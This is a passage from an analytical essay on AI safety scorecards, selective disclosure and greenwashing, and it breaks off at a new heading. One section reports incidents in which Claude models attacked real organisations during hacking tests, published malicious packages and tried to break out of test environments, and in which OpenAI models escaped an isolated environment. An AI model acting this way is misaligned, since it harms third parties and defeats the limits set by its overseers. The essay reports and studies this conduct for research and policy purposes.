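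A public grade can rest on secret evidence, but secrecy changes what readers have to take on trust. A parent who doubts a rating of homework help can try the app, but they can't safely check a rating for biological weapons. The developer holds most of the evidence for that rating and also benefits from a good grade.

### Risks outside the app

A consumer rater doesn't need permission to test a public app. Common Sense Media asks companies for information before it starts, but it finishes the assessment whether or not they reply. It couldn't assess a company's security or an unreleased model without the company's cooperation.

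Theft of a model is one example of a risk that is hard to score. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, distinguish between a model's abilities before and after its developer adds safeguards. App users get the version with safeguards, but someone who stole the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, could get a version that refuses nothing. Two apps might refuse every request for help with a weapon and earn identical scores, even if one company protected its weights far better than the other.

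Bowen and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2025 and found that outside evaluators were mostly testing models with safeguards in place. They recommended that companies report results both with and without safeguards to approved government bodies, which could receive details too sensitive for the public.

For the same reason, a consumer scorecard can't assess the models a company uses internally. A developer could use a new model for its own coding and research months before releasing it to customers. If the model tampered with a safety test during that time, no assessment of the consumer app would reveal it. The 2026 incidents in which models attacked real systems also happened during testing rather than in consumer use. A company-level index can cover internal use and security, but it then depends heavily on what the company is willing to disclose.

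### Who bears the harm

Even an accurate severe-risk grade might not help a parent choose a chatbot. Suppose chatbot A seriously harms 2 in every 1,000 children who use it in a year, and chatbot B harms 1 in 1,000. A parent who switches their child from A to B cuts the child's risk by 1 in 1,000, and the family gets the whole benefit.

Now suppose that A's developer also has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that would harm 80 million people, about 1% of the world's population, and that B's developer poses no such risk. Suppose too that this chance falls in proportion to how many of A's ten million customers leave. Each customer who leaves then lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by one in a billion.

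| Effect of one family switching for a year | Through chatbot harm | Through catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the risk to the family's own child | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 billion |
| Expected number of people worldwide spared harm | 0.001 | 0.08 |

On these numbers, switching does 80 times as much good by reducing the risk of catastrophe as by protecting the child, but nearly all of that good goes to strangers. A parent thinking only about their own child can reasonably ignore the catastrophe column. Economists would expect a market to provide too little of this kind of safety, because the people paying for it receive almost none of the benefit.

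These numbers are invented, and the comparison is sensitive to them. A catastrophe that harmed 100 people would still be large enough to count under California's SB 53, but the expected number of people spared would fall to one in ten million, far below the benefit to the child. The comparison also generously assumes that the risk falls each time a customer leaves. Someone planning an attack can use chatbot A whether or not parents do, and a developer may not notice the loss of a few families.

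### Whether severe risks belong with regulators

Some people conclude that regulators should handle severe risks and that consumer labels should leave them out. This view has a lot of merit. A government can pay for an uplift trial once on everyone's behalf, keep the dangerous details secret, demand access to unreleased models, and make rules that bind every developer. Parents comparing apps can't do any of these things. Bruce Reed took a similar view when he left the largest risks to national safety institutes.

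The usual reply is that shoppers aren't the only people who read scorecards. Employers may buy AI for thousands of staff, and they have a selfish reason to care about autonomy risk, since an agent that exceeds its instructions might delete their files. Journalists can report a grade to a large audience, as several outlets did with the Future of Life Institute's index. Voters can support rules that apply to every company, including those whose products they never use. One voter, like one customer, rarely changes the outcome, but people can vote for stricter rules without giving up a chatbot they like.

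This is a good argument for publishing severe-risk ratings somewhere, but a weaker one for putting them on the label that parents read. Employers and journalists can look up a company index instead. The case is stronger for voters, because many of them will never seek out a specialist index, and a child-safety rating may be the only AI rating they see.

The case for regulators is also mainly about who should do the testing, and it doesn't rule out sharing the results more widely. A government institute could run a trial, withhold the sensitive parts and publish a short finding for any scorecard to reprint. The finding would be uncertain and perhaps a year old, so it would be a poor guide to choosing a chatbot, but it might still be good enough for someone deciding whether AI companies need stricter laws.

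## Whether a good chatbot-harm score implies low severe risk

A scorecard that leaves out severe risks could still give some warning of them, just as a thermometer measures only temperature but helps a doctor look for an infection. Premise 2 is that chatbot-harm scores give no such warning.

Suppose a rater scores 20 chatbots on crisis conversations and, separately, on severe risk, with higher scores meaning safer on both. If the two sets of scores are positively correlated, chatbots that handle crises well also tend to be less dangerous, and a parent who picks the top-rated one for crises gets some protection against severe risk without knowing it. If the correlation is zero, the crisis score doesn't help predict severe risk. If it is negative, the chatbots with the best crisis scores tend to be more dangerous, and a parent who takes a good crisis score as general reassurance would be better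 off without it.

A correlation only compares chatbots with each other, though, so one of the 20 would still rank first even if all of them were too dangerous to release.

Nobody seems to have directly measured the correlation between child-safety ratings and severe-risk results. The closest evidence comes mostly from research on AI benchmarks, with a little from company scorecards, and few of the benchmarks involve anything like a distressed teenager.

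### How capability moves safety scores in both directions

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether safety tests measured anything more than general capability. They scored 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled the results so that every test had the same average and spread. The weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as each model's capabilities score. They then ranked the same models on a range of safety tests, with higher meaning safer, and correlated each ranking with capability.

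| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | Not knowing facts useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

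For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the SAT and ACT mathematics tests, which are meant to measure the same thing, correlate at about 0.82. Around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability. A developer could train a bigger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and announce progress on safety. The researchers call this safetywashing, or presenting something as progress in AI safety when it is not.

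The last row is less surprising than it looks, because the hazardous-knowledge test marks a model down for every correct answer. A model that knows more is therefore almost bound to do worse, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. The test also measures knowledge, not how much a model would help someone do harm. Still, if ETHICS correlates with capability at 0.822 and the biological part of the hazard test correlates with it at −0.875, then across the same models the two safety scores must correlate with each other at about −0.44 or lower. Models that were better at recognising right and wrong tended to know more about dangerous biology.

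The likely mechanism is that greater capability may make a model both better at supporting a worried teenager and more useful to a poisoner. Common Sense Media credits Claude with remembering earlier signs of distress when a user later asks something that looks innocent, and says this capability makes Claude both more helpful and safer. The same skill at following a long exchange would also help someone troubleshoot a laboratory procedure.

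That doesn't settle the question for products, because developers can add safeguards as capability grows. For example, a model with more knowledge of virology can also refuse more virology questions. The models in the 2024 study are also long out of date.

### What later studies found

Newer work mostly finds weak relationships, not strong negative ones. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured whether models were inclined to act dangerously, rather than whether they could. Safety on that measure had a correlation of only about 0.10 with general capability. Cybersecurity and self-proliferation were among the areas where models were most inclined to misbehave.

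Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran several safety tests for AI agents on the same 18 models and got different rankings from each. They also give a good reason to distrust small samples. The correlation between recognising safe behaviour and refusing harmful tasks was −0.64 with seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but 0.02 with 18. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws produced a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

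Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they put models in fictional scenarios where the models could blackmail someone or leak secrets. Among the first 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones behaved worse, with a correlation of −0.44, but the correlation weakened to −0.16 across 40 models.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. BBQ accuracy, a widely reported measure of bias, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. Desai and colleagues point out that the disagreement may only mean that words like "bias" cover several different things. But if scores on one test don't predict scores on another test of the same named harm, it would be odd for them to predict a different harm.

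### Comparing content safety with frontier risk

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *DeepSight*. They tested language models on content safety, which covers harmful requests, false statements and similar problems in text. They also ran 14 models through nine tests of what they call frontier risk, including deception, manipulation, deliberate underperformance and hazardous knowledge.

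Zhang and colleagues sort models into four content-safety tiers and name the model families typical of each. The table lists these tiers alongside the frontier-risk score of the model they tested from each family.

| Model | Content-safety tier (1 is best) | Frontier-risk score (higher is safer) | Frontier-risk place out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 70.9 | 5 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 1 | 64.6 | 12 |
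| GPT-4o | 2 | 73.6 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 | 70.2 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 68.4 | 9 |
| InternLM3-8B | 3 | 66.1 | 11 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4 | 74.9 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 | 69.2 | 8 |

A reader who chose a model from the top content-safety tier could have picked one that was among the least safe on frontier risk, and the safest model on frontier risk was in the lowest content-safety tier. The rank correlation across these eight models is about −0.2, which is best read as no visible relationship, given what happened to Wang and colleagues' seven-model result.

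The overall frontier-risk score also hides how much a model's results vary between tests. Kimi K2 Thinking came first overall but scored 1.1% on manipulation, the joint lowest result. DeepSeek-R1 did best on deliberate underperformance and worst on hazardous knowledge. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety strengths don't transfer between dimensions, which is broadly right but a little overstated. Their results put GPT-4o first or joint first on four of the nine tests, although they say that no model leads on more than two.

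If strengths don't carry over from one frontier risk to another, a severe-risk score that covers only some of those risks has the same weakness as a child-safety rating. A good result on deception wouldn't justify confidence about manipulation.

### Comparing grades within the company index

In the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C- for current harms, while Meta got a D-. Overall, Meta got a D+ and the other two got a D-. A reader who used the current-harms grades to rank how well these companies had prepared for severe risks would have put them in the wrong order, because Meta has published a framework for managing dangerous capabilities and the other two have not.

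Meta's low grade came largely from its record, because the index had no benchmark results for Meta's flagship model. Reviewers mentioned a $375 million jury finding over children's safety and incidents with sexualised companion chatbots. These issues are fairly close to what a family scorecard covers, but the current-harms domain also includes privacy, watermarking and military use, so it measures more than chatbot harm.

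Across the full set of grades, however, companies that do better on current harms also tend to do better on existential safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the three best grades in both categories, and the rank correlation across all nine companies is about 0.8. On its face, this is decent evidence against premise 2, but the correlation depends entirely on those three companies. The other six all got an F for existential safety, with current-harms grades ranging from C- to F. Companies with more money and staff may do more of everything, and nine companies are too few to tell whether that explains the correlation or the two kinds of safety are really linked. The existential-safety grades also measure how well companies have prepared for severe risks rather than how dangerous their systems are.

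In the test results that the Institute collected for its panel, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Max Preview had the best score of eight models on HELM Safety, a set of tests covering violence, fraud, harassment and similar harms. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 ranked first on AIR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse a wide range of risky requests. On a separate test of refusing hazardous virology questions, where 0 is best and 100 is worst, Qwen scored 99.5 and GLM 98.4, so they apparently refused almost none of the questions.

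xAI had the opposite pattern. It got an F for current harms, with reviewers citing the use of its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of people, including minors. Yet Grok 4.3 scored 43.9 on the virology test, almost level with the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 42.3. Across the eight models, HELM Safety and virology refusal do have a moderate positive correlation of about 0.55, but a sample that small could easily produce it by chance.

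### Claude's "Moderate" rating and the 2026 incidents

Common Sense Media published its "Moderate" rating of Claude in March 2026. Four months later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic had checked for such incidents after OpenAI reported that several of its own models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

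In the Anthropic tests, Claude was prompted to do a hacking exercise and told it was in a simulation with no internet access. It did have access, because of a configuration mistake. In one case, a model attacked and took data from a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, where the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

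Anthropic first described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. In a fuller report in September, it retracted that description and concluded that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had been reckless in pursuing the task. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, one model, Claude Mythos 5, kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no sign of a goal beyond the exercise. These are Anthropic's own findings, although it has also given the evaluator METR wide access to investigate.

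It would be unfair to fault the rating for these incidents, because Common Sense Media tested the consumer app with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. The incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, an unreleased research model and an early version of Opus 4.6, working alone for 10 to 34 hours without the cybersecurity safeguards that customers get. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to attack anything.

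Anthropic's later simulations come closer to a fair comparison because they included two of the models behind the rated app. In a simulated hacking exercise that couldn't be solved within its rules, Opus 4.6 took at least one severely harmful action in 21% of runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 27%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. In ordinary software tasks that could be finished only by crossing a boundary, Opus 4.6 tried to break out of its test environment in 56% of runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, the highest rate of the eight models tested. By contrast, Common Sense Media had found Claude's boundaries around emotional attachment in conversation "clear and consistent".

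These percentages come from simulations in which an AI auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour, so they don't describe what happens in the app. They do show that a model can be steady with a lonely teenager and still push past limits when it has a task to finish, and a parent could not have guessed the second behaviour from the first.

A severe-risk rating might not have helped much either. Anthropic says its own pre-release checks did not reveal misbehaviour this serious, so a rating based on those checks would also have missed it.

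### Failures that may share a cause

It is reasonable to think that some chatbot harms and some severe risks have the same cause. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers argued that chatbot-linked suicides and psychosis, as well as AI-assisted cyberattacks, come from models that are too eager to go along with the user. A chatbot gives users what they asked for both when it agrees with a delusion and when it agrees to write malware. If so, a test of how well a chatbot avoids going along with a troubled teenager would also provide some evidence about misuse.

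The best evidence that a good chatbot-harm score implies low severe risk concerns refusals. Wang and colleagues found that models which refused to carry out harmful tasks as agents also tended to resist jailbreaks in conversation. The correlation across 19 models was 0.72 after adjusting for the models' knowledge, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.17 to 0.97. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalysed the data from *Safetywashing* and found that scores on safety tests which don't just follow capability were mostly weakly correlated with each other, except for the three jailbreak tests, which agreed closely.

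Family scorecards already reveal some weaknesses that are relevant to severe risks. Common Sense Media's testers got Claude to write realistic suicide notes and detailed plans for hiding evidence of violence by presenting the requests as fiction. People use the same trick to get around safeguards on more dangerous subjects, so a bad result on such a test may be a useful warning about misuse.

Honesty under pressure looks like another good candidate for a shared cause, because a model that won't lie when pressured ought to be safer both for a vulnerable user and for a developer checking its work. The results so far are not very encouraging. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking were the two best models at not lying under pressure, but they scored only 4.4% and 1.1% on manipulation. In the results collected by the Future of Life Institute, GLM 5.1, the model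 that refused almost none of the virology questions, was slightly more honest under pressure than Claude Opus 4.7.

Even where a shared cause exists, filters can hide it. A developer might add a filter that detects messages about suicide and displays a hotline, without changing how readily the model gives in to users. Or it might add a filter for cyberattacks and leave the crisis replies alone. Anthropic found that its filters for hacking requests would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, regardless of whether the underlying model would have complied. A scorecard tests the model and its filters together, so a chatbot's crisis score could rise sharply while the tendency that links it to severe risk stays the same.

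## How true but selective information misleads: evidence from greenwashing

A good chatbot-harm score is weak evidence about most severe risks, so a company could mislead people about its product just by quoting the score accurately. This is selective disclosure, which means publishing true, favourable information while omitting less favourable information that matters at least as much. Some safetywashing works this way. Researchers have mostly studied the practice in companies' environmental claims, where people call it greenwashing, so most of the evidence below is not about AI.

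### Reporting reductions while emissions rise

In the 1990s the US government set up a voluntary registry where companies could report what they were doing about greenhouse gases. To attract as many participants as possible, it let a company report its total emissions, its reductions, or "just a single activity", according to the Federal Register's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006).

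Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared these reports with electric utilities' actual emissions. As a group, participating utilities reported reductions while their emissions rose, whereas those that stayed out cut their emissions. Participation had no significant effect on how a company's carbon intensity changed over time.

NRDC's *Reported "Reductions," Rising Emissions* (2001), from an environmental group that wanted binding limits, shows how companies could mislead without lying. FPL Group, a Florida power company, reported 18.3 million tons of reductions for 1999, relative to an estimate of what its emissions would otherwise have been. But its yearly emissions had grown by 24.9 million tons since 1990. FPL gave the registry both figures, so it wasn't hiding the increase there. TXU, in Texas, is a better example of selective disclosure. It reported 20.9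 million tons of reductions from individual projects, including the ordinary running of a nuclear plant, but gave no figure for the change in its total emissions.

A utility might reply that its emissions would have grown even faster without those projects. NRDC answers that if every reported reduction were real, the industry's carbon intensity, which barely changed during the 1990s, would have risen by 3.5% without them. NRDC thought such a rise unlikely.

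### Leaving things out without lying

Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, limit the word to selective disclosure that gives a company "an overly positive corporate image", though greenwashing can also include false claims. In one of their examples, the cruise line Royal Caribbean promoted its advanced wastewater treatment as a sign of environmental progress. Only 3 of its 26 ships had the system, and those ships sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest.

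TerraChoice's *The "Six Sins of Greenwashing"* (2007) suggests that omissions like this are far more common than lies. The marketing firm recorded 1,753 environmental claims on 1,018 products in large North American stores. It judged that 57% of the claims had a "hidden trade-off", such as paper advertised for its recycled content with no mention of the pollution from making it. Under 1% of the claims were false.

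These percentages are rough. TerraChoice found fault with all but one of the products, so its test was very strict. Trellis' *Is TerraChoice Greenwashing?* complains that a later edition of the study didn't publish the evidence behind its verdicts, and that TerraChoice sold verification services to the kind of company it criticised.

TerraChoice objects to a company emphasising one environmental issue only when this hides a trade-off. The same distinction applies to AI scorecards. Openly choosing a narrow subject, as the Youth AI Safety Institute does, isn't selective disclosure, because the institute doesn't sell a chatbot and has no results on weapons to withhold.

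A company can turn the same rating into selective disclosure by quoting it as proof that its product is safe. Suppose a rater finds that a chatbot poses a low risk to teenagers. An advert could fairly say "rated low risk for teenagers". Shortening this to "rated low risk" would still be true, but it would no longer tell readers what the rater tested. The developer would also be disclosing selectively if it advertised the rating while withholding internal results showing that the model gives useful help with weapons.

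If the developer has never tested for weapons, the advert might mislead people just as much, but the developer isn't withholding a bad result. If the advert says "independently proven safe", the developer has gone beyond selective disclosure and made a claim the rating doesn't support.

### How to measure what is missing

Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, studied companies that publish figures for relatively harmless kinds of pollution and leave out the worst ones. Their measure of this is:

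**gap = share of relevant indicators disclosed − share of total damage those indicators represent**

An indicator here is a figure for one environmental impact, such as how much methane a company releases. The gap ranges from −1 to 1. A positive gap means a company has published plenty of figures but left out some of the most important ones.

An earlier draft, Marquis and Toffel's *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, gives the example of an imaginary railroad with 27 relevant pollutants. The railroad looks very open because it publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%. But those 22 cause only 51% of its environmental damage, and the five it leaves out cause the other 49%. The gap between the share of pollutants it reports and the share of damage they cause is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30.

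To calculate this for real companies, the researchers bought estimates of the damage each pollutant does from Trucost, an environmental data firm. Trucost worked out how many tons of each pollutant a company was likely to release and multiplied them by a cost per ton, which was $31 for greenhouse gases. People can argue about that price, but the pollution happens every year and governments keep registries of much of it.

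The gap measures how lopsided a company's disclosures are, not how much it discloses, so a company that publishes nothing gets the same gap of 0 as one that publishes everything.

### The coverage gap of an AI scorecard

The same formula can apply to a scorecard. Its coverage gap is the share of relevant risks it covers minus the share of total expected harm that the covered risks account for. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability.

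Take an invented scorecard that covers 9 out of 12 risks, or 0.75, and leaves out autonomy, deception and misuse uplift. Its coverage gap depends on how much of the expected harm comes from those three:

| Harm carried by the three omitted risks | Harm carried by the nine covered risks | Coverage gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35 |
| 25% | 75% | 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.75 − 0.90 = −0.15 |

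The scorecard is the same in every row. Someone who believes the first row will think the scorecard leaves out most of what matters, while someone who believes the last will think it concentrates on the right things. They disagree about whether three of the twelve risks carry more than a quarter of the harm.

There are no agreed damage weights for AI to settle this. Suppose chatbot harms kill 1,000 people a year and an AI catastrophe would kill a million. With a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, the expected toll from it is 10,000 deaths a year, or 91% of the total. With a chance of 1 in 100,000, it is 10 deaths a year, or 1% of the total. If the catastrophe could come only from the three omitted risks, the coverage gap would be 0.66 under the first estimate and −0.24 under the second. There is no registry of past AI catastrophes to show which estimate is closer to the truth.

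The result also depends on how finely someone divides the risks. If we added the three severe risks to KORA's list of 26 child-safety risks, KORA would cover 26 out of 29, or 0.90. If those three accounted for half the expected harm, the gap would be 0.40. But someone who sorted KORA's 26 risks into three broad groups would count 3 out of 6, or 0.50, and the gap would be zero, even though KORA's tests hadn't changed.

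So a published coverage gap for an AI scorecard would mostly reflect the views of whoever chose the weights and the list. The formula is more useful for identifying what people disagree about. A critic who says a scorecard leaves out "the most important risks" should be willing to say roughly how much harm they think those risks carry.

### Why punishing greenwashing can lead to silence

Investors or customers might try to protect themselves by assuming the worst about anything a company doesn't mention. The trouble is that a company sometimes says nothing because it doesn't know. Lyon and Maxwell built a mathematical model of this problem, which works as follows:

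1. A company has two activities that affect the environment. Each succeeds or fails, and everyone knows the chance of success in advance.
2. The manager may or may not learn how each activity turned out. Outsiders can't tell what the manager knows.
3. The manager decides which known results to publish, aiming for the highest possible share price. Lying isn't an option, because outsiders can verify whatever the manager publishes.
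4. If the manager publishes one success and nothing about the other activity, an activist investigates. The activist sometimes finds a hidden failure and makes the company pay for hiding it, perhaps through a boycott.
5. Later, everyone learns all the results.

The activist punishes only partial disclosure. A company that admits a failure pays no penalty, and neither does one that publishes nothing at all.

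The manager faces the hardest choice after learning of one success and one failure. Without an activist, the manager always publishes only the success. Investors know this and discount the share price a little. They can't discount it fully, because an honest manager who had learned only of the success would publish the same thing.

Some invented numbers show what happens when an activist gets involved. Suppose each success is worth $10 million to the company and a failure is worth nothing. The manager has a 50% chance of learning each result. Hiding a failure carries an expected penalty of $4 million, which is the cost of getting caught multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Lyon and Maxwell's equations then give these values for two companies, each with one known success and one known failure:

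| What the manager publishes | Company with a 90% chance of success | Company with a 30% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Both results | $10 million | $10 million |
| Only the success, after the expected penalty | $15 million | $9 million |
| Nothing | $15.5 million | $3.5 million |

The 90% company does best by publishing nothing. Investors already expect it to succeed, so silence barely worries them, while admitting a failure would hurt the company much more. The 30% company does best by publishing both results, because investors expect it to fail and one proven success is good news. Without the penalty, both companies would have published only the success. The activist has therefore ended greenwashing at both companies, but the public learns more about the 30% company and less about the 90% company.

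Whether a company stays silent also depends on how much it knows about itself. If the penalty is large enough to rule out greenwashing, a company with a mixed record stays silent when its chance of success is above 1/(2 − θ), where θ is the chance that the manager learns each result. When θ is 50%, the cut-off is 67%, so a company with a 90% chance of success stays silent. When θ is 95%, the cut-off rises to 95%, and the same company publishes everything because investors assume that the manager knows the results and treat silence as a sign of bad news.

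Lyon and Maxwell take this as a reason for governments to encourage companies to measure their environmental effects properly. In their model, a manager has no reason to measure these effects voluntarily, because not knowing them is a useful excuse.

If this carries over to AI, criticising companies for quoting narrow ratings would work better if they also had to test for severe risks. No company in the Future of Life Institute's index has run an uplift trial on its flagship model, so none has a bad result from one to hide. Criticism alone might just lead a fairly careful developer to say less about safety.

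In this highly simplified model, the activist follows a fixed rule and investors draw the most accurate conclusion they can from whatever they see. Real readers may not notice that anything is missing, which would make selective disclosure more rewarding than it is in the model.

### What companies do under scrutiny

Marquis and colleagues applied their measure to 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries, using data from 2004 to 2007. Companies that did more environmental damage disclosed less selectively, even though they had more to hide. This was particularly true in countries where they faced more scrutiny and were more exposed to global norms of openness.

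In the draft's analysis, a company that was one standard deviation more damaging had a gap about 0.1 lower, or nearly half a standard deviation. Having more environmental groups per person in a country made no clear difference to companies overall, but it strengthened the link between damage and fuller disclosure. The same was true of stronger civil liberties. This supports the researchers' explanation, since campaigners have more reason to watch a heavy polluter.

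The average gap was also below zero, at about −0.05 for companies listed only at home and −0.11 for those listed abroad, so the typical company gave more weight to its serious impacts than to its minor ones. Some companies did disclose selectively in this way, but it was evidently not the norm.

I expect part of the result comes from how the measure works, though. In steel and cement, greenhouse gases cause most of the damage, so a company that publishes only its greenhouse gas figure automatically gets a low gap.

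The researchers controlled for each company's broad industry and for whether its country had joined the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it. Companies may also be candid for reasons other than scrutiny. In *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality*, Kim and Cheng (2024) studied American companies with poor environmental records and found support for an explanation based on the information's financial importance.

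The results fit Lyon and Maxwell's prediction that companies with bad reputations will disclose more under pressure. So does an example they describe. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, major oil companies doubled, on average, the space their annual reports gave to environmental issues, although more space doesn't necessarily mean more candour.

There is less evidence for the prediction that pressure leads some companies to disclose nothing. Marquis and colleagues' measure can't easily detect this, because a company that stops publishing gets a gap of 0. Kim and Lyon found that utilities under pressure from environmental groups were less likely to join the government registry. They think the groups saw the registry as greenwashing. If so, the pressure probably prevented some misleading reports, but it also reduced the total number of reports.

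### Selective claims by AI companies

Documented cases of AI companies misusing a consumer safety rating are hard to find. The closest is a mild one, in which the education nonprofit Khan Academy celebrated Common Sense Media's rating of its AI tutor, Khanmigo. *Four Stars for Khanmigo* said that the tutor scored well on safety, trust and privacy, and ranked above ChatGPT and Google's Bard.

But the post also said that the reviewers had found problems with mathematics and occasional gender stereotypes, and it pointed readers to the full review. It didn't claim that the rating covered anything beyond an educational tool. This is close to how a company ought to quote a narrow rating.

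Two later publications complicate this case slightly. A later version of the review, Common Sense Media's *Khanmigo*, rated the overall risk "Low" and disclosed that Khan Academy was a distribution partner, while saying that partners don't influence ratings. Khan Academy's post doesn't mention a partnership, though it may not have existed yet. Common Sense Media (2025) then found moderate risks in AI assistants for teachers, including Khanmigo's, when schools use them without proper training and oversight. A company that kept advertising only the older rating would be omitting relevant information, even if its original post had been fair.

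The shortage of cases is weak evidence that companies behave well, because most consumer ratings of AI are recent and few have been good enough to advertise. OpenAI's promotion of ChatGPT for Teens raised a different problem, since it advertised protections, not a rating. When a protection fails, as the parental alerts often did in Common Sense Media's tests, the company has overstated its claim, regardless of what it left out.

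There is more evidence about how developers report their own safety tests. Bowen and colleagues criticised "selective reporting" in early 2025, meaning that companies published results for a model either with its safeguards or without them, but rarely both. Their examples varied a good deal:

- Google reported dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. It said the model refused more often than earlier ones but didn't give the rates.
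- Meta said in one sentence that it hadn't detected meaningful uplift from Llama 3.1, without making clear which version it had tested.
- Anthropic reported weapons-related tests of a version of Claude that rarely refused, but not of the version with safeguards.
- OpenAI reported both kinds of result for its o1 model.

Google's choice is the most like greenwashing, because results with safeguards will usually look better. But Anthropic left out the results that would probably have been more flattering, and none of these examples shows that a company hid a bad result. Like the investors in Lyon and Maxwell's model, outsiders can't tell whether a company never ran a test or ran it and didn't publish the result.

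They also have few ways to check what companies do publish. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published test results for 5,816 AI models, covering abilities as well as safety. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. In 96.5% of cases, the report lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported the same kind of result, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of those details and the developers supplied none. These gaps make selective reporting hard to detect, but they don't show how often it happens.

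Public attention may have made polluters' disclosures more thorough, but it doesn't seem to have had that effect on AI developers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. About three-quarters had a section or field on safety. More popular models did not have more thorough safety documentation, and the developer's identity mattered much more than popularity. Still, downloads are a poor measure of scrutiny, because a model can be popular with programmers without any journalist or campaigner looking at it. The study also measured thoroughness by counting safety-related keywords, and a developer can use plenty of those while leaving out its worst result.

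## Whether people read a partial score as an overall verdict

Selective disclosure works only on readers who don't allow for missing information. Premise 3 is that many don't, so a parent who sees a good child-safety rating takes it as a verdict on the whole product. A well-known argument in economics implies that readers should allow for missing information. The evidence on whether they do comes from a laboratory game, consumer psychology, website seals and experiments with AI labels. Nobody seems to have tested this with an AI safety scorecard.

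### Why a sceptical reader shouldn't be fooled

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out the argument in 1981. Suppose three companies sell chatbots that differ only in safety. A fully informed buyer would pay $30 a month for the safest, $20 for the middle one and $10 for the least safe. Each company knows how safe its chatbot is and can either prove it for free or say nothing, but it can't lie.

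| Who has published | What a buyer will pay for a chatbot with no published result |
|---|---|
| Nobody | $20, the average of all three |
| The safest | $15, the average of the other two |
| The safest and the middle one | $10 |

The safest company publishes because buyers will then offer it $30 instead of $20. Buyers then know that a silent company isn't the safest, so they offer silent companies only $15, and the middle company does better by publishing too. Only the least safe company is still silent, so buyers can tell that it is the least safe.

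All this depends on buyers asking why a company is silent. If half of them don't, and still value a silent company's chatbot at $20, buyers will value it at $15 on average. The middle company still publishes, but the least safe one now gains $5 a customer by saying nothing. The argument also depends on the company having the information, an assumption Lyon and Maxwell dropped in their model of greenwashing.

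Readers also have to know what a company could have revealed to notice when a scorecard omits it. Car buyers notice when an advert leaves out the price, but most parents have never heard of an uplift trial, so they wouldn't notice if one were missing. Even specialists would struggle with AI test results, because the tests are often poorly documented. Reuel and colleagues scored the documentation of AI benchmarks against a list of what it should contain, and the median benchmark's documentation contained 10.7% of the list.

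The other problem is that the rater, not the company, chose the items. Common Sense Media leaves out weapons because it focuses on children, so the omission is not evidence about any particular chatbot, and a reader who assumed the worst would also be mistaken. It is sensible to keep one's earlier view of the weapons risk, perhaps adjusting it slightly after a good score, since a chatbot that resists tricks on one subject is somewhat more likely to resist them on another. Readers make a mistake when a good score changes their view of an untested risk by more than that.

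### What people do with missing information

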